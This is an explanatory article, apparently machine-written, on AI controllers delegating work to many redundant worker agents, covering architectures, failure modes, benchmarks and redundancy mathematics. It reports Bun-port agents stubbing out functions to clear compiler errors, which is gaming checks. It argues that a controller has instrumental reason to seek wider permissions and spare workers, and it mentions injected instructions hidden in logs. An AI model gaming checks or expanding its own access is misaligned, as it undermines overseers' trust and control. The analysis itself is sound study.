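# Delegating action from an AI controller to many redundant agents: robustness, failure and oversight

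## What a controller with many low-level agents is

An AI system can act on the world through a single agent, or through a controller that divides a job among many low-level agents, called workers, and collects their results. The controller is an agent or program that sets goals and assigns the work. Developers of language-model systems usually call it an orchestrator. Each worker carries out its assigned piece of the work and makes some decisions itself. "Low-level" refers to a worker's place below the controller, not its ability, and a worker can run on the same model as the controller or on a smaller, cheaper one.

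*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a program that plans a step towards its task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. The agents in the study run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the outcome back to the model.

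Having many low-level agents is useful because when one fails, another can do its job. Whether this works in practice depends on how the agents are connected and what they have in common. These features also affect how easily people can monitor the system or switch it off.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers relied on redundancy long before language models existed. Fault-tolerant computers, which are designed to keep working when parts break, commonly run the same calculation on three units and take the majority answer, so that two working units outvote a faulty one. Aircraft control systems use this scheme. In swarm robotics, which was modelled on ants and bees, many simple robots follow local rules to complete a task together, and losing any one robot makes little difference. Researchers in multi-agent systems, a branch of AI, studied how separate programs with their own knowledge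 and goals can divide up a problem. Their older designs include blackboard systems, in which programs post partial results to a common store. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that those designs assumed messages in a fixed format. Language-model agents accept instructions in ordinary prose, and an operator can start a hundred copies of one agent from a single specification.

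Several developers now offer such systems. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "Agent Swarm" that splits a task into sub-problems and runs them in parallel. Moonshot puts its limit at 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The company trained the orchestrator but not the sub-agents, which Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares to training a football coach and not the players. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a controller that is partly ordinary code, in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor used a long-running swarm to build a web browser from scratch.

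The practice is much less established outside software development. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They found that organisations ran many agents but rarely set out to connect them into one system. The clearest exception was coding tools in which an orchestrator starts worker agents.

### A running example: 100 agents repairing servers

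Suppose a company runs several thousand servers and gives a controller 100 workers to repair faults on them. This example is invented, but similar systems exist. Reid and colleagues list an incident-response agent for Microsoft's Azure cloud and a trial by the telecommunications company Telstra in which agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a similar two-layer design internally to reproduce and fix software bugs, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*. A "Router" keeps the shared context and assigns tasks, and "Workers" carry them out and report back.

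One night the company's monitoring software reports 60 faults. The controller gives each fault to one worker and leaves 40 workers idle. It tells worker 17 that the web server behind the online shop is returning errors, and instructs it to get the server answering requests again and to report within twenty minutes. Worker 17 may restart programs and delete temporary files on that machine, but it may not touch customer data.

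Worker 17 reads the server's log and finds that the disk is full. It deletes old temporary files, restarts the web server and requests a page as a test. The page loads, but without prices, because they come from a database on another machine. Worker 17 reports that it has cleared the disk and that the prices are missing. The controller loads the page itself and confirms this. It sees in its records that worker 41 is already repairing the database, so it keeps the shop fault open. Once worker 41 reports success, the controller tests the page again, closes both faults and returns both workers to the idle pool. If worker 17 had stopped responding, the controller would have given the job to an idle worker after twenty minutes.

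Worker 17 completed its assignment, but the shop still did not work. Only a check against the original purpose, a shop that customers can use, revealed the remaining fault. Reid and colleagues call the lack of such a check a "task verification gap" and count it among the conditions that make multi-agent systems prone to failure. This check is one part of a controller's job. According to Kim and colleagues, an orchestrator also decides how to combine the workers' outputs, whether it can override a worker's decision, whether memory carries over between rounds of work, and when the work counts as finished.

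### Different tasks, the same task, and tasks that need one another

It is hard to judge reliability from the number of workers alone. When 60 workers each repair a different fault, they are dividing the labour. If worker 17 fails and nobody replaces it, the shop stays broken, however well the other 59 repairs go. Kimi's developers give a similar example, in which 100 sub-agents look for the leading creators in 100 different YouTube niches, with only one sub-agent on each niche.

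Redundancy means having more workers able to do a job than the job needs, so that some can fail. The server system's 40 idle workers provide redundancy, and the system can create more by assigning three workers to one puzzling fault and comparing their diagnoses. Idle workers help when another worker stops, while comparing answers helps in the harder case where a worker carries on and reports something false. According to the trade press article *Claude Code's dynamic workflows take on the tasks that were too big*, the subagents in Anthropic's coding tool divide the work and also check one another's findings.

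Because that definition requires a substitute to be able to do the work, an idle worker without the password for the database servers cannot stand in for worker 41, even if the two are copies of the same program. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes orchestrators whose delegates specialise, for example in writing code or querying databases. A team of ten such specialists may have no redundancy. Agents that share a task may also lack it. In one demonstration of Kimi's swarm, 20 "writers" each continue the same novel in a different literary style, so none of them is spare if the reader wants all 20 versions.

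Interdependence means that one worker's success depends on another's output, resources or continued running. For example, worker 17 needs worker 41's output because the shop needs the database. Two workers that copy backups over the same network line compete for a resource. A worker that runs a substitute server must keep it running while another worker repairs the original. The term was used earlier in the study of power, water and communication networks. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite as evidence that infrastructures depend on one another in practice as well as in theory.

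Most real systems mix all of these relations, sometimes within one small group. Three workers that diagnose the same fault are redundant, since the controller can lose one and still have an answer. If all three read their evidence from one log server, they also depend on that server, and adding more workers does not remove that dependence.

### How much a worker decides

Workers differ in how much they decide for themselves. The least autonomous execute an exact command, such as "restart the web server on machine 212". A program that does only this has no loop of planning and observing, so it is not an agent as Reid and colleagues define the term in their 2025 report. A worker with slightly more discretion follows a repair manual step by step and chooses between branches that somebody wrote in advance. Reid and colleagues call a chain of language-model steps along such a fixed path a "workflow",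 which they also distinguish from an agent.

Worker 17 is well above that on the scale, because it received a goal and some limits and chose the means itself. At the high end, an agent also finds its own tasks. DeepSeek's system comes close to this. Global Times reported that when developers discuss a possible bug in a group chat, the system can try to reproduce the bug and find a fix without being asked. Most difficulties with large groups of workers arise in the middle and upper parts of the scale, where the controller knows what it asked for but not what the worker will do.

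### The four usual arrangements

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system by its agents, the environment they act in, the links they communicate through, and the policy that directs them and combines their results. They compare four patterns of links. In the table, a single arrow means a one-way report and a double arrow means messages in both directions. The link counts follow from the paper's definitions, and the last column shows where each pattern usually falls on the scale of worker autonomy.

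| Arrangement | Diagram | Links for 100 workers | Worker autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | worker → collector ← worker | 100 | Middle: each finishes its job alone (low if it runs a fixed script) |
| Hub with workers | worker ⇄ controller ⇄ worker | 100 | Low to middle: from exact commands to free choice of means |
| Peers | every worker ⇄ every other worker | 4,950 | High: workers also settle who does what |
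| Hub whose workers also communicate | worker ⇄ controller ⇄ worker, plus some worker ⇄ worker | 100 plus the chosen peer links | Middle to high: workers settle details among themselves |

With independent workers, the controller hands out the 60 faults once, and a collector gathers 60 reports at the end. Nobody corrects the workers during the task, so each one needs a reliable script or enough autonomy to finish alone. In Kim and colleagues' version, the collector joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so a false report ends up in the result.

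The running example is a hub. The controller sees each report before it decides what happens next, so it can use even the simplest workers by sending one command, looking at the outcome and sending another. This reliance on the controller is also the hub's weakness. Reid and colleagues (2025) note that the workers in such a system generally do not see the whole task, so if the controller divides the work badly, the mistake affects every worker downstream.

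Peers have no controller above them while they work. Workers 17 and 41 would have to discover for themselves that the shop needs the database, and then agree on which to repair first. The peers in Kim and colleagues' work exchange arguments in rounds until they reach a consensus. If every worker communicates with every other, the number of communicating pairs grows quickly, since *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 workers. A controller can still use a peer group as it would a single worker, by giving the group one goal and waiting for one answer.

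In the mixed arrangement, worker 17 asks worker 41 directly when the database will be ready, while the controller continues to assign faults and close them. Workers don't have to route such questions through the controller, but the controller no longer sees every message that influences a repair. None of the four patterns is best for all work; in Kim and colleagues' measurements, the ranking changed with the type of task.

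The pattern of links only partly determines how much autonomy workers have. A hub can give its workers a lot of freedom, and a designer who wants predictable repairs can restrict what peers may do. But workers that consult one another must decide whom to ask and what to do with the reply, so the two patterns with peer links rarely suit workers that only execute commands.

### Coupling, common-cause failure and cascade

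Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one agent affects another. If worker 17 restarts the shop as soon as worker 41 reports that the database is ready, the coupling is tight, and a mistaken report does damage before anyone can intervene. If the restart waits for an hourly check, the coupling is looser and there is time to intervene. Designers can also loosen coupling by giving each worker a separate workspace. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes an option to run each subagent in its own working copy of the code, so that one worker's half-finished edits do not disturb another's.

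A common-cause failure occurs when several workers fail from one shared cause, without any of them affecting another. Suppose all 100 workers use the same repair manual, and one command in it deletes the wrong folder. If 30 workers run that command on the same night, they break 30 servers.

A cascade is a failure or error that passes from worker to worker through their dependencies. For example, worker 41 restores an outdated copy of the database, worker 17 then brings the shop back online with last year's prices, and a third worker copies those prices into the search index.

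The two can look alike to someone watching the alerts, because in both cases many things go wrong within a short time. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the workers had not been linked. The 30 servers would still have broken, but the old prices would have stayed in the database. The two can also combine. Workers built on the same language model tend to overlook the same things, and Reid and colleagues observe in their 2026 study that this makes them less able to correct a faulty input from one another. If worker 41 overlooked the date on the database copy, worker 17 may well overlook it too.

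## Why a controller delegates, and what delegation costs

The company in the running example could give all 60 faults to one capable agent, which would repair them in turn, rather than use 100 workers. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual arguments for splitting the work. Agents can specialise and run in parallel, the system can survive the failure of one of them, and a central controller keeps the plan coherent. Some of these arguments have much better evidence than others.

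### What the controller gains

The most obvious benefit of delegation is speed. If repairs take ten minutes on average, one agent needs ten hours to fix 60 faults. Sixty workers need only as long as the slowest repair, plus the time the controller spends handing out jobs. Dependencies limit this gain, since the shop cannot recover before the database does, however many workers are free.

Delegation can also speed up planning. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) is about a service that runs as several identical copies, called replicas. Software decides when to recover each replica by simulating the consequences of its options. A single planner has to consider every combination of actions across the replicas, which comes to 1,024 for ten replicas with two possible actions each. In the simulations, exact planning by a single agent became intractable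 above three replicas. When several agents planned in parallel, computing time stayed nearly constant as the number of replicas grew.

Delegation also lets the agent that has the information make the decisions. Worker 17 could send the server's log to the controller and wait for a command after every step, but if a repair takes 30 steps and each exchange takes 20 seconds, the exchanges alone add ten minutes. If the connection fails, a worker that waits for commands has to stop, while one that has a goal and some limits can finish the repair. However, a worker cut off from the controller may act on outdated instructions. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) list distributed decision-making among the claimed advantages of multi-agent systems, but argue in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that the usual benchmarks, which consist of isolated reasoning problems, do not adequately test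 for it.

Another reason to delegate is that workers can have short contexts. A model's context is the text it works from, and models often use a long context poorly. An agent that repairs 60 faults one after another accumulates 60 logs in its context, but if each fault goes to a separate worker, each worker has only one log. A planning tool by He and colleagues applies the same idea. When a user asks to change part of a plan, the tool gives the model only that part with its inputs and outputs, because the full plan and conversation can introduce irrelevant details and cause more formatting errors.

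Separate agents are only one way to keep a context short. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a single agent that picks the skills each job needs from a library. The agent performed nearly as well as multi-agent systems, with less delay and far fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. Once the library grew past a certain size, the agent chose badly, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse with one another.

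Delegating to cheaper agents can save money because simple tasks, such as deleting temporary files, don't require the best model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between spending a fixed budget on one stronger agent and spreading it over many. Spreading it can work better because each extra unit of computing improves a single agent less than the one before.

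On a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that seven hub teams mixing stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak controller did better than weak workers under a strong controller. Pairing a strong controller with weak workers is the obvious way to save money, but the comparison did not count the savings.

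Dividing the work also lets a designer limit each agent's permissions. A single agent that repaired everything would need every permission, so one mistake, or one malicious instruction hidden in a log, could affect every system. Worker 17 has no access to customer data, so a malicious instruction cannot make it expose or change that data. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an error but do not make errors rarer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service team in which only one agent could change the database. They detected no reduction in wrongful changes compared with a single agent that held all the tools.

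Finally, if a worker crashes, the controller can replace it and lose only about ten minutes of work. A lone agent that crashes in its seventh hour may lose its record of what it has repaired, unless it saved its progress. Spare workers can also outvote a faulty one, though several workers must then do the same job, and the controller itself remains a point of failure.

### The designer's reasons and the controller's

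Some of these reasons matter only to the designer. A company wants low bills and narrow permissions, and it may find a narrow agent's log easier to read. He et al. add clear accountability to these reasons. A controller whose only goal is to get the shop back online gains nothing from a rule that keeps worker 17 away from customer data, and the rule is an obstacle if it slows the repair.

Speed and spare workers would help the controller with almost any goal. Suppose one worker has a 90% chance of completing a job, and adding a second, independent worker would raise the chance to 99%. A controller that picks actions by their chance of success will start the second worker if doing so takes few resources. This holds whether the job is to repair a server or to write a novel, even if nobody has given the controller a separate desire for more workers. For the same reason, the controller has reason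 to seek wider permissions and keep idle workers running, which the designer may not want.

The argument assumes that the controller chooses actions by their expected results. A controller that follows a script doesn't weigh results, and for one that does, a charge for each extra worker can make delegation the worse choice. Today's controllers delegate largely because developers instruct or train them to, as Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator, so their delegation is weak evidence that they choose actions by expected results.

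### What coordination costs

Workers and controllers communicate through messages, and a message leaves things out. Worker 17 reads several thousand lines of log and reports two sentences. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, analyse this loss with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *X* is the log, *M* the worker's message and *Y* the controller's conclusion, and the controller learns about the log only through the message, then

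*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However hard the controller thinks, it cannot recover what the message omitted. A single agent that has the log itself does not suffer this loss. With the same amount of thinking, and if it uses its context perfectly, it should do at least as well as a team. The condition about context is where a team can gain. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team has more computing to spend.

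The orchestrator used by Yang and Shi's team planned without seeing the technical descriptions of the database agent's tools. As a result, the agent carried out only about a quarter of the data-changing orders exactly as written.

Workers also duplicate effort. In one of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, agents craft objects in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. When a controller had three workers, it assigned one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and the third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

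Coordination also leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Kim and colleagues counted 7.2 turns of reasoning and response per task for a single agent, 11.4 for independent workers, 26.1 for peers, 27.7 for a hub and 44.3 for the mixed arrangement. They report the same average budget for each, 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and the hub arrangement about 170. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, although they tested no more than nine.

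A controller with many different workers must also know which of them suits a job. *MonoScale* (2026) reports experiments with up to ten agents. For pools of hundreds or thousands, it names context length as the main bottleneck and suggests first retrieving a short list of relevant agents. The running example mostly avoids this problem because its 100 workers are alike.

Shared resources cause conflicts even between unrelated jobs. One worker may restart a database while another is copying from it. A lock, which reserves a resource for one worker at a time, prevents such conflicts but makes the other workers wait.

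### Kim and colleagues' measurements

Experiments can test whether the gains outweigh these drawbacks. The current version of Kim and colleagues' study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in the four arrangements described earlier, usually with three workers. One model was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks. The researchers kept tools and prompts the same throughout, and matched computation by allowing the single agent more rounds of reasoning to offset the team's parallel work.

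| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (hub) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (hub) |
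| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (independent) |

On Finance Agent, the hub raised the success rate from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. The task divides easily, since one worker can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and independent workers lowered the success rate from the single agent's 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change from the single agent across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%, despite these large differences.

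Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when a single agent already did well. They put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, based on a regression equation fitted to the results. In that equation, the number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's success rate has a coefficient of −0.236. The two effects cancel at 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average success rate, or roughly 45%. An agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves little room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

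This mechanism is plausible, but the exact figure is uncertain. The first coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. After that correction, the analysis still shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, which is a weaker finding. The 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. The table also contains exceptions, since peers gained on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the hub lost on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored below 45%.

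Kim and colleagues also report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and a hub 4.4 times. These are "trace-level" estimates of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in records of each run. They are not rates of wrong answers, since a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and nothing can fail 17 times as often as that. Independent workers failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as a single agent. The paper puts this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

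The strongest models in the main experiments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. Kim and colleagues also tested three later models on BrowseComp-Plus, and the best team beat the single agent with each of them, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The mixed arrangement was not the best for any of the three, although their equation had predicted it would be best for all of them.

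### Later tests

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service, in which a user supplies information bit by bit. Their preregistered experiment compared a single agent with a hub of three agents over about 7,950 conversations. The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Tool descriptions were missing, so the experiment tested a poorly informed controller. Yang and Shi disclosed the problem and built a correction, but did not rerun the full experiment with it.

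Other researchers have asked whether teams outperform single agents only because they use more computing. When Tran and Kiela gave both the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams did worse than one model that answered several times and took its most common answer, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and checker used two to three times as much computing as one agent but only matched its score of 73.9%.

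*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons between teams of agents and single agents from many studies. On average, teams scored 3.2 percentage points lower than a single agent that answered once, though they did better in 37% of the 358 comparisons. One study supplied half of these comparisons, and the gap was 1.0 point when every study was weighted equally. Teams scored 5.1 points lower than a single agent that could make several attempts.

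Some results favor using several agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found gains of 1.3 points for agents that debate and 2.7 points for a layered group that combines several models' answers, at comparable computing cost, though *PACE* notes that the match was approximate. A more striking case is *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs of their correctness. With agents working in sequence, extra computing was better spent on a second, separate attempt than on the first after about 22 calls to the model. With a team that split the proof into sub-goals, this point came after about 1,200 calls. A proof can be divided into parts, and software can check each one.

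Most of these studies measure how many answers are correct for a given amount of computing. They cast doubt on whether a team reasons better than one agent, but a team that is only as accurate as one agent may still finish much sooner or keep working after a crash.

### A large case: the port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a job delegated mainly for speed. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. He wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Over 11 days in May 2026, he ran about 50 scripted controllers, which Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time.

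The work was easy to divide. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and Claude first wrote a guide to translating them consistently. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which were queued as jobs for the 64 agents. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not affect, so the same tests could be run on both the old and new versions.

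The agents still interfered with one another. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four copies with 16 agents each and banned the commands. Later, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and heavy tests crashed the machine several times. Some agents also got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

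The new version passed the whole test suite on all platforms before Sumner merged it. It still had 19 known regressions (it broke things that had worked before), which the team has since fixed. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, more than 110 for every token written. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

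If all 64 agents had worked without a break, one agent would have needed nearly two years to do the same work. The real figure is lower because the record of changes has many quiet hours. Nobody ran a single agent for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation of Anthropic's coding tool, which is some outside evidence that the result is in use.

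### When delegation pays

A simple estimate of the time saved needs four numbers. Suppose a job has *N* parts, each of which takes one agent *t* minutes. The controller spends *h* minutes per part on assigning it and checking the result. The longest chain of parts that must wait for one another takes *L* minutes. One agent needs *Nt* minutes, and a team with enough workers needs at most about *Nh* + *L*. Delegation saves time when

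*Nh* + *L* < *Nt*.

Suppose each of the 60 server faults takes ten minutes to repair and the controller's share is one minute. The longest chain, the database repair followed by the shop repair, takes 20 minutes. One agent needs 600 minutes and the team about 80. If checking a repair took as long as making it, *h* would equal *t* and extra workers would save no time.

Suppose the controller splits worker 17's repair among four workers. One reads the log, the next deletes the old files, another restarts the web server and the last tests the page. Each step takes two and a half minutes and must wait for the one before, so *L* is ten minutes. The team needs about 14 minutes, while worker 17 alone needs ten, and the workers may lose a detail at each handover.

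The time saved must also be worth the extra tokens. If assigning and checking a repair uses 15,000 tokens, the company pays for 900,000 more tokens to finish the night's repairs almost nine hours sooner. That is probably worthwhile when customers can't use the shop. For routine updates that nobody is waiting for, one agent is cheaper.

The company should test accuracy separately, and *PACE* recommends measuring the single agent first. If one agent repairs 57 of the 60 faults correctly, the company should delegate for speed and not expect more workers to improve accuracy. If it repairs only 20, a team might do better on faults that divide into separate parts. The company should try this on a sample first, because Yang and Shi's team did worse than the single agent in both cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain.

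## How redundancy makes a reliable whole from unreliable agents

A controller with more agents than a job needs can keep some in reserve, start several attempts and use one that succeeds, or have several agents vote before any agent acts. Each method uses extra computing to improve reliability.

The formulas below assume that workers fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Copies of one language model often make the same errors, so all three methods are usually weaker than the formulas imply.

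### A spare that takes over

If each worker independently completes a repair with probability *p* = 0.9, one spare raises the chance of success to 99%, because the repair fails only if both workers do.

Spares are worth more in a common pool. With no spares at all, the chance that all 60 repairs succeed is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Now let *n* workers draw on one queue of faults, each taking at most one job that night. All the repairs succeed if at least *k* = 60 workers complete one, and the probability of that is

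the sum of *C*(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over all *i* from *k* to *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* workers from *n*. Ten spares raise the chance to 91%, and 20 raise it above 99.99%. If the company instead reserved one particular spare for each fault, it would need 60 spares and would reach only 55% (0.99⁶⁰), because a fault whose worker and spare had both failed could not draw on the others.

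All these figures assume that the controller notices every failure. Suppose it misses a share *m* of them. Each attempt then ends the job in one of two ways: with a real success (probability *p*), or with a failure that the controller takes for a success (probability (1 − *p*)*m*). After any other outcome the controller tries again. However many spares it has, the chance of a real success cannot exceed

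*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

If the controller misses half the failures, this limit is 94.7%, however many spares it has. A timeout can detect a crashed worker, but not one that reports a repair it never made. It can also mistake a slow worker for a crashed one. If Worker 17 is only slow and carries on after its replacement has started, two workers will be changing the same server.

### Several attempts, of which one must succeed

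For a hard fault, the controller can put several workers on the same job from the start. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each worker has a 30% chance of finding the cause, 13 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one finds it. This is the most powerful of the three methods because it works even with workers that usually fail.

The controller still has to identify the right diagnosis among the 13. If it tries them in turn and stops at the first that passes a test, the limit from the previous section applies again. With *p* = 0.3 and a test that lets through one wrong diagnosis in ten, the accepted diagnosis is right 81% of the time, however many attempts the controller makes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large the gap between having a correct answer and identifying it can be without any test. At least one of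 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

The method therefore suits jobs with a strict check that is easy to run, such as code with a good test suite or a mathematical proof that software can verify. The attempts should also run on copies, because thirteen workers testing different theories on the live server can do a lot of damage before one of them turns out to be right.

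### A vote before acting

When no such check exists, the controller can ask several workers and take the majority answer. A majority of five is right when at least three voters are, so the formula for the pool of spares gives the probability of a right answer, with *n* = 5 and *k* = 3. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the chances that exactly five, four or three are right are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which add up to 99.1%. With three voters, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

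*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on voting in competition mathematics, traces the practice to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If every voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. For example, five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. Adding attempts can also lower the score when time is fixed. In the same paper, one model's score fell from 31 to 26 when attempts rose from 8 to 32 under a fixed time limit, because each had less time.

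The one-half condition applies when there are only two possible answers. With more than two, the right answer only needs to be the most common one, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that it can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. In an example from *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no answer 10% of the time. The most common of 16 replies is correct 7.4% of the time if all the model's errors are the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

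The wording of the question affects how reliable a majority vote is. When the controller asks which of 200 programs caused a fault, wrong votes may be spread across many programs, but when it asks whether to delete a folder, every wrong vote supports the same answer. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), adding voters lowers the majority's error rate only to the share of questions that each voter is more likely than not to get wrong.

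### Von Neumann's unreliable machine

The component that counts the votes can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* whether a machine could compute reliably when all its parts sometimes fail, including the parts that correct errors. The work began as lectures in January 1952 and was published in 1956.

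His starting point was the majority vote among identical machines that fault-tolerant computers now use. He built it from a part that he called a majority organ, which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose each organ malfunctions with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

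ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If organs that each take a majority vote of three inputs malfunction 1% of the time, and 10% of the inputs are wrong, 3.7% of the outputs are wrong. Another vote on three such outputs lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to 1.03%. It never falls below 1%, because the last organ itself malfunctions that often. If organs malfunction more than one time in six, repeated voting instead pushes the error rate towards 50%.

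Building a whole computer this way requires far too many parts. Von Neumann's construction roughly triples the number of parts with each further step in a calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he said exceeded the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

He therefore devised a second method, multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires. If at least 93% of the wires carry a signal, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% do, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation on the bundles, a "restoring organ" shuffles the wires so that errors don't stay together, then takes votes among small groups of them. This pushes a bundle that has drifted to 85% back towards 100%. No single organ decides the result, so the reliability of the last organ no longer limits that of the whole.

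With organs that malfunction 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time, and one of 5,000 wires only a few times in a million. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, would need 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He considered this much redundancy impractical with the technology of his day. He also called it unrealistic to assume, as he had, that a part always fails at the same rate, whatever its inputs and history.

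Later work confirmed that the overhead is partly unavoidable. Gács (1986) explains that reliable computation with unreliable components needs massive parallelism, because information stored anywhere in the machine decays unless something actively maintains it.

A controller for language-model workers has an easier task than von Neumann's machine because it can count votes with ordinary code, which makes mistakes far less often than a model does. The restoring organ is still relevant because errors accumulate at every step in a long chain of work, and a single vote at the end comes too late to correct them.

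### MAKER: a vote at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes after each step. It was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that is right on 99% of moves has about a 37% chance of making 100 moves without an error, and practically no chance of making a million.

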